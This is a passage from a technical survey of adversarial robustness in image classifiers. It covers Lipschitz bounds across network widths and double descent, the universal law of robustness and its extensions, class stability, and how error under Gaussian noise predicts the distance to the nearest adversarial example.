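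The inequality gives only an upper bound on the slope, and its factor ‖W‖ can change with width. The curvature result also assumes squared loss, but the networks used cross-entropy. The argument explains why flat minima and small slopes occur together, but not why wide networks end up in flat minima.

### How far apart the bounds are

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the true Lipschitz constant. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training example, and the upper bound is the usual product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. They also recorded the average Jacobian norm.

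On a toy problem with two input values and 45 training points, the lower bound on the steepest slope was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. A search over a million points in the input region found a steepest slope of 144.2, much closer to the lower bound. Khromov and Singh explain that scores change fastest near the boundary between classes, where the training points lie.

For deep networks the upper bound is almost meaningless. In ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, and it was already around 10²⁷ before training. Standard transformers have no finite upper bound. The lower bound could in principle be just as far below the true value. To check, Khromov and Singh measured the slope of the smaller ResNet18 at midpoints between the 1,000 ImageNet images where it was steepest. The slopes grew by less than a factor of two.

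They then trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups. All three measures rose up to the interpolation threshold and fell after it, as did the test loss. On CIFAR-10, one set of networks gave these lower bounds:

| Width | Parameters | Lower bound, training images | Lower bound, attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 |
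| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 |

The number of parameters passes the number of training images, 50,000, between widths 11 and 12. For the last column, PGD moved the images by up to 0.5 in ℓ2, which hardly changed the estimate.

The upper bound's trend is less consistent. In fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset with 40 numbers per example, the upper bound rose again at the largest widths, as did the test loss. But Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, found no meaningful fall in the upper bound as their networks grew, although test error fell.

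Even the lower bound is useful for comparing whole networks but gives little information about single images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between the loss on an image and the Jacobian norm at that image.

### Smooth fits to wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting the training data smoothly is enough to produce low test error, whatever a network has learned. They measured smoothness at training images using the norms of the loss's Jacobian and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. They restricted the Hessian to directions that keep the image realistic. They also averaged both norms along paths of altered copies of each image, made by erasing progressively more of its fine detail.

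Both norms peaked near the threshold and then fell. The large networks were smooth even around a mislabelled photograph, so they confidently gave the wrong label to a wide range of altered copies. Polynomial regression had suggested instead that a large model fits a wrong label with a narrow spike and stays close to the truth everywhere else.

Two further experiments show that networks can fit their training data smoothly without being accurate on test data. In one, the group corrupted 80% of the training labels in each of 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. Large networks still fitted all the data smoothly, but test error showed double descent only on the untouched classes. In the other, every CIFAR-10 training label was wrong or random. Loss slopes still peaked near the threshold and fell as the networks grew wider, while accuracy stayed close to chance.

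Khromov and Singh varied the share of shuffled labels from 0% to 100% at 15 widths. At a fixed width, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose with label noise while the network could still fit the labels, then fell. Their explanation starts from the extreme case where labels carry no information about inputs and the network is too small to memorise them. The best function it can learn then gives the same output everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero.

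### What happens when something other than width changes

The empirical Lipschitz constant does not track test error over training time. In the 2023 experiments it only grew as training went on, even while the test error of wide networks fell for a second time. The 2022 experiments did find a second fall over training time, but in the slope of the loss. That slope is the slope of the scores multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the training label. This difference shrinks as the network becomes confident, so the loss can flatten while the scores get steeper. Growing confidence cannot explain the peak across widths, because Gamba and colleagues found that confidence rises steadily with width.

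The amount of training data also complicates the link between smoothness and test error. When Khromov and Singh increased the MNIST1D training set from 100 to 4,000 examples, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew roughly as the 0.37th power of the number of examples, or about fourfold. More data normally reduces test error, so the larger constant here probably reflects a function that has learned more.

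There is a theoretical reason to expect some causal effect. Khromov and Singh, like Forouzesh and colleagues, split squared test loss into bias and variance. In their fully connected networks the bias was almost the same at every width, so the variance produced the peak. They compare each prediction at x with the prediction at the zero input, and obtain

variance ≤ 3 (C̄² + average of C²) · average of ‖x‖² + 3 · variance at zero,

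where C is the constant of a single network and C̄ that of the average of all the networks. Small constants limit the variance. Large ones merely allow it to be large, and the bound is far above the variance they measured.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh capped the layer norms of fully connected networks on MNIST1D, which weakened the peaks in both the Lipschitz bounds and the test loss. In another run, they penalized the lower bound during training, and test loss improved although the upper bound hardly moved. This supports a causal role for slopes near the data, at least for these small networks. The evidence about test error is weaker, because a penalty on slopes also discourages extreme scores, which can reduce the loss by itself.

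### Error under attack

Neither study by Gamba's group measured robust error. The 2022 paper says its measures describe average sensitivity, and that its randomly chosen paths are unlikely to hit the directions an attacker would find. Khromov and Singh came closer by plotting the loss on test images that PGD had altered at several budgets, but they didn't report the share of images misclassified. The loss rose substantially with the budget, while the lower bound stayed about the same.

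The constant alone could not give that share without the score margins.

Gupta and colleagues measured the Lipschitz constant and the error under attack. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, at ten widths each, and attacked 1,000 test images with an ℓ2 version of PGD and with AutoAttack over a range of budgets. Wider networks had lower error under attack, even where extra width no longer improved ordinary accuracy. Checks for known ways in which attacks fail found no problem. For the fully connected networks and the ResNets, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant matched the ranking by robust accuracy. However, the group kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, a form of early stopping, and ordinary test error had no peak. The experiment therefore cannot show whether robust error peaks at the threshold along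 with the constant.

Adversarially trained networks do show such a peak. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust test error peaked at a width factor of 5, well before the networks could fit their attacked training images. It then fell to 51.4% at width factor 10 and 48.8% at 20. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaced ReLU with SiLU, an activation function without a corner, and the peak disappeared. The SiLU network at width factor 4 did as well as the ReLU network at 15. This fits the idea that smoother functions resist attack better, but the activation function also affects how training proceeds.

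However, Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that a very large number of parameters can increase robust error after adversarial training. They derived an exact formula for this error in two-layer networks with random, fixed first-layer weights, in the limit of large models and datasets.

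## The law of robustness: how many parameters a stable fit needs

Wide networks in the double descent experiments had gentler slopes around their training images than networks just large enough to fit them. Part of this pattern follows from a theorem that Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved for a very wide range of models in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Under certain conditions, a model with few parameters can fit noisy data only if its output changes steeply somewhere. In their result, a smooth fit needs about d times as many parameters as a rough one, where d is the number of values in each input.

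### Fitting below the noise level

Suppose the n training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, each with an input x of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1. The label is g(x), the average label for that input, plus random noise. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label around g(x), averaged over inputs. For instance, if annotators flip each ±1 label with probability q, σ² is 4q(1 − q), which is 0.36 when q is 10%.

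Even g itself has an average squared error of about σ² on the training set. A model whose training error is σ² − τ, for some positive τ, has therefore fitted part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability over the draw of the data, every such model satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Here Lip(f) is the global Lipschitz constant in ℓ2, p is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The proof needs two conditions besides noise. The parameters must not be astronomically large (at most a polynomial in n and d), and the inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a few such distributions.

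The bound holds for all functions in a model class at once, so it does not depend on the training method. Compressing a large, smooth network into a small one does not avoid it. If only s weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the formula, and the size of the original network matters only through a logarithm.

The bound is nearly tight for smooth fits. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie far apart, so one can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ on each training input xᵢ and add the bumps. The sum fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. Describing it takes n(d + 1) numbers, which are the coordinates and labels of the training data.

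### Isoperimetry

In geometry, isoperimetry relates the volume of a region to its surface area. In high dimensions it has a surprising consequence, which is that a function that changes slowly is almost constant. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, f differs from its average by 1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. With L = 50 the bound on that fraction is above 1, so it gives no information.

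Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, and so do uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube, when the inputs have length about 1. Nobody knows whether photographs do. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) shows that the same rate √(nd/p) holds under a weaker condition, in which the probability of a large deviation only has to shrink exponentially in t instead of t². This result applies only to models with at most about 16 parameters per training example.

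### Why few parameters force a steep function

The proof starts with a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L and n inputs with random labels of 1 or −1. To fit the labels exactly, f must equal 1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the others. These two values are 2 apart, so at least one of them is 1 or more away from the average of f. By isoperimetry, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About n/2 independent inputs would all have to fall where f takes that value, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

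Next, take a class of N such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd / log N).

A network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but we can replace each one with the nearest point on a fine grid. The number of grid points N is about (1 + 60WJ/τ)^p, where W is the width of the parameter region and J is the largest change in the output per unit change in the parameters. So log N is p times a logarithm, and the bound becomes √(nd/p) up to a logarithmic factor.

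For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model f with a training error of σ² − τ must correlate with the noise, meaning the average of f(xᵢ) times the noise in yᵢ is at least τ/4. A smooth f has almost the same value at every input, so its product with the noise averages out to about zero. A correlation of τ/4 is therefore about as unlikely for a smooth f as an exact fit.

The grid is also the reason for the condition on parameter size. A single parameter of unlimited size would be enough, because it could encode a position in a list of smooth functions so long that, for any given data, one of them fits. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network that does this with a specially constructed activation function.

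Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever the size of its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this bound is again √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation function. The proof puts the grid on the functions instead of the weights. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except where its neurons bend it, each along one hyperplane. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so if the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope changes by at most 2L at each bend, however large the weights are.

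### The scale for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. With p = 10 million parameters,

√(nd/p) = √15.36 ≈ 3.9.

The value is about 12 for a network with one million parameters and 1 for one with 154 million.

These numbers are only a scale, as the constants show. Peter's explicit version of the theorem is

Lip(f) ≥ (τ/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), with Q = p ln(48WJ/τ) + ln(16/δ),

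where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With c = 1 and the most favourable values of the rest (τ = W = J = 1), the 3.9 shrinks to 0.004. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the truth may be much closer to 3.9. His theorem also requires nτ² ≥ 4,096 ln(16/δ). For δ = 0.05, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 meet this condition only if τ is at least 0.69. The noise level cannot be smaller than τ, so in a two-class version of the problem annotators would have to flip at least 22% of the labels.

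The Lipschitz constant also depends on the input's units. The theorem's standard examples have inputs with a length of about 1, whereas pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube whose diagonal is √3,072, or about 55. Shrinking this cube until its diagonal is 1 makes every slope about 55 times steeper, so a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 in the theorem's units is only 0.07 per unit of pixel distance. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could then move the output by at most 0.035. The labels 1 and −1 are 2 apart, so a network with this Lipschitz constant would be very hard to attack.

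Bubeck and Sellke also made a looser comparison with experiments, which they call highly speculative. Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. With d = 784, nd is 47 million, which is too high to match these results. But images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives an nd of roughly one to ten million. The same reasoning for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet because the networks were too small.

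The comparison between the theorem and the MNIST experiments is inexact, because the theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in ℓ2, while the experiments measured test accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, worst-case stability and robust test error "a fantastic open problem".

### Noise and other ways around the law

The argument depends on the noise. Without it, the true function g might be smooth, need few parameters and fit the training data perfectly, and then no lower bound on the Lipschitz constant could hold.

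Carefully labelled datasets have little label noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. With two classes and random flips, that gives a noise level of 0.13. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting σ² as the difficult part of a task, such as the few per cent of MNIST digits that a good ordinary model gets wrong, but their proof does not cover this interpretation.

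A model can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could stop training as soon as the training error reaches σ², and that early stopping had already helped in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

The law also gives only a necessary condition. A network with far fewer than nd parameters that fits the noise must be steep somewhere, but a larger network can be steep as well. Simone Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two simplified kinds of model theoretically, using their own measure of sensitivity. Models with random, fixed features remained non-robust at every size. Models that approximate a network by its behaviour near its initial weights, with a symmetric activation function, became as robust as the law permits once p exceeded about nd. So a network's parameter count does not determine its Lipschitz constant, let alone its error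 under a given attack.

The law also does not restrict the average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope over the input distribution is exponentially small. The average Jacobian norms that Novak and colleagues measured could therefore be tiny even in a network that must be steep in a few places to satisfy the law.

### Data without isoperimetry

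Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. For models with p parameters of limited size, they prove

Lip(f) ≥ (τ/32) · √(n / (p ln(36WJ/τ) + ln(2/δ))),

which is of order √(n/p). The factor d disappears because a smooth function can vary much more over an arbitrary distribution than over an isoperimetric one. In a general bounded region, the probability that f differs from its average by t falls as exp(−t²/L²), leaving out constants, with no d in the exponent.

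| Parameters p | √(nd/p), with isoperimetry | √(n/p), any bounded data |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 1 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| 154 million | 1 | 0.02 |

For CIFAR-10, the general bound drops to 1 at 50,000 parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions. They see this as consistent with experiments in which networks robustly fitted CIFAR-10 with one million parameters and ImageNet with 10 to 100 million. Bubeck and Sellke suspected that ImageNet networks of a similar size were too small to be robust. The two groups disagree about what counts as a robust fit, so these experiments don't support one bound over the other.

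Wu and colleagues also say the √(n/p) bound proves the two-layer conjecture for networks with limited weights. But Shmalo states the conjecture in terms of neurons, not parameters. A network with m neurons has about md parameters, so √(n/p) is smaller than the conjectured √(n/m) by a factor of √d.

Under their other bound, any function that fits the data below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order τ·n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. Among n points in a bounded d-dimensional region, neighbours are at most about n^(−1/d) apart, so a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points must change over that short distance. For CIFAR-10 with d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound adds nothing. With an effective dimension of 15, it would be about 2. More data makes a smooth fit to noise harder, which Wu and colleagues call the curse of big data.

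Another of their theorems shows that for any learning method that only returns functions with Lipschitz constant L, some distribution keeps the average test error well above the noise level unless n is exponentially large in d. With L = 1 and d = 10, fewer than 524,288 training examples leave a squared test error of at least σ² + 0.25 on such a distribution. Smoothness therefore does not guarantee low test error, because the true function may be rougher than the method allows.

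### Class stability in place of the Lipschitz constant

These theorems concern functions that output a number. A classifier outputs a class, so its output jumps at the boundary between classes and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of its scores is a poor substitute because it depends on their scale. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use class stability S(f), the average input margin, which depends only on the boundary between classes.

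For two classes, they bound how much a set F of classifiers can overfit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in F satisfies

test error − training error ≤ R + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012. R is the Rademacher complexity of F, which measures how well the best classifier in F can match labels chosen by coin flips. If F is finite with ln|F| ≥ n, every classifier in it has a class stability above S, and the inputs satisfy c-isoperimetry, then (under mild conditions on the shape of the regions)

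R ≤ K · max{ 1/√n, (√c/S) · √(ln|F|/(nd)), 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)) }

for a constant K. Greater stability shrinks the middle term in the same way as a smaller set of classifiers would.

The proof replaces the jump at the boundary with a ramp. The margin of an input is its signed distance to the boundary, positive where the classifier outputs 1 and negative where it outputs −1. The margin has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved. Multiplying the margin by 2/S and cutting it off at −1 and 1 gives a ramp that equals the classifier at every input whose margin is at least S/2 in absolute value. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 2/S, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument applies to it. The last term in the bound covers the inputs with smaller margins, which are rare because the margin changes slowly and isoperimetry keeps it close to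 its average.

This step also explains why an average is enough in the theory. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, the margin differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Under the theory's assumptions, two models with equal average margins could not have very different errors under attack, as the models in the example at the start do.

From the bound on R, von Berg and colleagues derive a law of robustness for classifiers. Let R* be the lowest test error of any classifier in F, and suppose R* is at least τ. Then, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is below R* by τ or more has

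S(f) < max{ (3K/τ) · √(c ln|F|/(nd)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/τ)) }.

R* can be positive because the labels are noisy or because no classifier in F is flexible enough for the task. The parameter count enters through ln|F|. If a network stores each of its p weights in 32 bits, F has at most 2^(32p) members, so ln|F| is at most about 22p. Leaving out constants, the limit on stability is √(p/(nd)). For CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.018 for a network with 50,000 parameters and 0.26 for one with 10 million. It reaches 1 only when p is of order nd.

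However, isoperimetry limits how stable a useful classifier can be. If a classifier gives each of its two answers on at least 10% of inputs, its signed distance is positive on some inputs and negative on many others. Because the signed distance hardly varies around its average, that average must be close to zero. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, class stability cannot exceed about 0.09, no matter how many parameters the classifier has. A classifier with greater stability gives nearly every input the same answer. It can still fit the training set by making small exceptions around individual training images, but its test error on balanced classes is close to 50%. Classifiers can be both stable and accurate if the data come from a mixture with a separate distribution for each class, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

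### Normalised co-stability

The bound above applies only to a finite set of classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke's grid does not extend it to infinite sets, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip almost every answer. Von Berg and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that answers 1 if the score w·tanh(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary is at x = 0 for every non-zero w, so class stability does not depend on w. But changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the answer at almost every input.

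To rule this out, the scores must stay away from zero. Normalised co-stability is the average of |g(x)|/L(g), where g is the score function and L(g) its Lipschitz constant. With more than two classes, the score margin replaces |g(x)|. Moving an input by a distance r changes the score by at most L(g)·r, so the input must move at least |g(x)|/L(g) to flip the answer. A Lipschitz certificate guarantees this radius at x, so normalised co-stability is at most the class stability.

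Normalised co-stability does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it can differ between two score functions that give the same answers everywhere if one is steeper in some places than it needs to be. The two kinds of stability are equal when the score is the signed distance.

Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite sets of classifiers, using co-stability in place of class stability and adding a term for the error that the grid introduces. The resulting law has the same form, and p must again be of order nd for a classifier to have both low training error and high co-stability.

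### Stability and width in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues then measured stability in networks of increasing width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they also used networks with a step function as the activation, so that the scores change discontinuously. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, and used five random seeds. They left out the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 128 because it had not reached 99% after 400 epochs.

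On CIFAR-10, the class stability and normalised co-stability of the fully connected networks rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same trend, but the usual weight norms did not. The convolutional and step-function networks also became more stable with width. Von Berg and colleagues explain the levelling off by the finite stability of the best possible classifier, since a network more stable than that would lose accuracy. But the fully connected networks reached only around 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, far from the best possible, so the explanation would have to refer to the best classifier that such networks can represent.

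The widest of these CIFAR-10 networks has about 36 million parameters, roughly a quarter of nd, so the experiment covers sizes at which the law still applies. Between widths 256 and 2,048, the limit √(p/(nd)) rises about fivefold. Von Berg and colleagues compare only the general shape of the curves, not the rate at which stability grows, so their results are consistent with the law but do not test its formula.

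The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception because their stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy, and the widest needed only two. Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the margins after the network classifies every example correctly, so the longer training made the narrow networks more stable. When von Berg and colleagues trained every width for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout. It also rose at larger widths when they extended the range to 16,384. Training time therefore changes stability even between networks that fit their data equally well, and comparisons across widths have to control for it.

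One experiment tested the role of isoperimetry on a simple task with 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs. When the inputs had small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it did on real images. With a larger variance, which makes the isoperimetric constant c larger, stability rose and fell irregularly and declined at large widths.

All the class stability values come from attacks, because computing exact margins is impractical. For each test image, von Berg and colleagues ran several ℓ2 attacks, including PGD, with budgets from 0.01 to 2.0 and recorded the smallest change that altered the answer, or 2.0 if no attack succeeded. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded, so most of the recorded distances are upper bounds, and the averages may be too high. Von Berg and colleagues instead describe the results as conservative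 lower bounds, because the true distance can be greater than 2.0 when no attack succeeds.

This way of measuring also limits what the experiment can show about attacks, because the stability values combine attack results at many budgets. Using them to predict robust error would amount to predicting one attack result from others. Their correlation with ordinary test accuracy across a handful of widths is evidence about the link between stability and ordinary test error.

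### From the law to robust test error

More, Das and colleagues (2026) take up Bubeck and Sellke's open problem in *Does Order Matter*, for models that output a number and use squared error as their loss. Let ρ be the attack budget in ℓ2 and L the Lipschitz constant of the model f. The training risk is the average squared error on the training set. The robust training risk is the same average after an attacker moves each input by up to ρ to maximize the error.

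Moving one training input from x to x′ changes the output by at most Lρ, so

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + Lρ.

Squaring this and averaging over the training set gives

robust training risk ≤ training risk + 2Lρ · (average of |f(x) − y|) + L²ρ².

The average of |f(x) − y| is at most the square root of the training risk, so the right-hand side is at most (√(training risk) + Lρ)². On new data, the robust test risk is at least the ordinary test risk, which no model can bring below σ². Subtracting one from the other gives a lower bound on the robust generalisation gap:

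gap ≥ σ² − (√(training risk) + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25 and a training risk of 0.04, the gap is at least 0.25 − (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.16 when Lρ is 0.1. When Lρ is 0.3, the lower bound is 0.25 − (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the less stable model does better under attack. The bound falls because a steeper model can have a higher risk on attacked training data, which narrows the difference between training and test. The robust test risk is at least 0.25 in both cases. The same steps applied to unseen data give limits on the robust test risk itself:

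test risk ≤ robust test risk ≤ (√(test risk) + Lρ)².

With a test risk of 0.36, the robust test risk is at most 0.49 when Lρ is 0.1 and at most 0.81 when Lρ is 0.3. A known Lipschitz constant therefore bounds the robust test risk only when the test risk and the attack budget are also known.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L for a model that fits below the noise level. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, their bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as that of Wu and colleagues. They then consider only functions whose robust loss on new data is small, with an average square of at most r. The bound for these functions depends on the budget ρ and on √(r/n). As n grows with ρ fixed, it approaches (σ − √(training risk))/ρ instead of growing indefinitely, where the training risk is the largest that the analysis allows. In the example above, this limit is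 0.3/ρ, the same value of L at which the lower bound on the gap reaches zero.

More and colleagues conclude that the order of the Lipschitz bound changes for the functions that training might actually reach. This is a change in the proven bound, not necessarily in the functions. Each function in the restricted set still fits its training data below the noise level, so the n^(1/d) bound also applies to it, and for large n that bound is stronger. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, which enters only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. More and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody has yet checked how close their inequality comes to the gap of a trained network.

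## Error in random noise as a predictor of the nearest adversarial error

The laws of robustness relate a model's stability to its size, but they do not show how close a particular network's errors are. Random noise can be used to estimate this with little compute. The share of noisy copies on which a prediction changes is only a loose lower bound on instability, as the linear example at the start showed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the share of noisy copies that a model misclassifies to calculate how far away the nearest error should be.

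### The half-space model

Ford and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n input values of an image x₀ that the model classifies correctly. They assume that the noise leaves the true class unchanged, so any noisy copy that the model labels differently is an error. If the model is linear and has two classes, its errors fill a half-space, everything on the far side of a flat boundary.

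Let D be the ℓ2 distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. The noisy copy x₀ + z is an error exactly when u·z is greater than D. The sum u·z is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + u_n²) = σ². The share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is therefore

μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

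D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. This distance does not depend on the number of input values n, but the length of the noise grows with n and is about σ√n. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. A 1% error rate among these copies thus implies an error 24 times closer. With only three input values, the typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

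*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already found this effect of dimension for classifiers with nearly flat boundaries. It also found that an attacker limited to m randomly chosen directions must move an input √(n/m) times as far as an unrestricted attacker. With 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions, that is ten times as far, compared with 55 times for random changes in the earlier linear example.

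The formula gives an ℓ2 distance, which is much less informative about an ℓ∞ budget. If the linear model above gives all 3,072 values equal weight, an attacker can reach the boundary by moving each value by 0.0042, about one brightness step. If the model uses only one value, the attacker has to move that value by 0.23, or 59 steps. Both models misclassify 1% of noisy copies, but an attacker with the standard budget of 8/255 can fool only the first at x₀.

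### Neural networks compared with the linear prediction

Neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. In a linear model, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33σ.

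The comparison between tolerated noise and distance to the nearest error covered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with training on Gaussian noise, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction. Its errors were farther away than the formula predicts, so the formula underestimates the stability of the kind of model that defenders build. Some of this departure may come from the attack, because PGD can miss the nearest error.

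For a single image, the nearest error can be much closer than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues let the attack aim for any wrong class, it found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. With a thousand classes there are many boundaries, and the one that random noise crosses most often need not be the nearest.

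### A guarantee for noisy copies

A theorem from geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a related result without any assumption about the model. Let E be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, whatever its shape, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy lands in E. Then for every ε ≥ 0,

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. Setting the left side to 1/2 gives the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, this median is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) whenever μ is below 1/2. The expression is the same as in the linear case, but here it is an upper bound for any model. The inequality is related to the isoperimetry condition in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, but it requires no assumption about photographs because the experimenter adds the Gaussian noise.

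If we treat the noisy copies as the test data, the inequality gives a lower bound on robust error based on test error. With σ = 0.1 and a test error of 1%, at least 9% of the copies are within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5, so no model with 1% error on these copies can resist an attacker who has the standard ℓ2 budget.

The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image x₀ to the nearest error. Suppose a model classifies everything within 5.71 of x₀ correctly and everything farther away incorrectly. About 1% of noisy copies fall outside that radius, so μ is again 1%. The nearest error to x₀ is 5.71 away, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula gives. The typical noisy copy still has an error within 0.17, as the inequality requires. A model could also have a tiny pocket of errors right beside x₀ that noise almost never hits. The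 theorem therefore does not imply the link between noise and attacks that Ford and colleagues observed for clean images in trained networks.

The guarantee also weakens in ℓ∞. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to other norms. For Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every input value, the right-hand side stays the same when ε is an ℓ∞ distance. With ε = 8/255 and the numbers above, the inequality guarantees only that at least 2% of noisy copies are within the budget of an error. The share is this low when the errors depend on a single input value. If they depend equally on all input values, it is practically 100%.

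Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to compare five networks with the ℓ2 limit on the distance to the nearest error. The median distances were already close to that limit. A network this close to the limit can move its errors much farther from its noisy copies only by making fewer errors in noise. Adversarial training lowered the error rate in noise on CIFAR-10, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of its gain against small attacks on noisy images to this reduction.

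### Testing defences with noise

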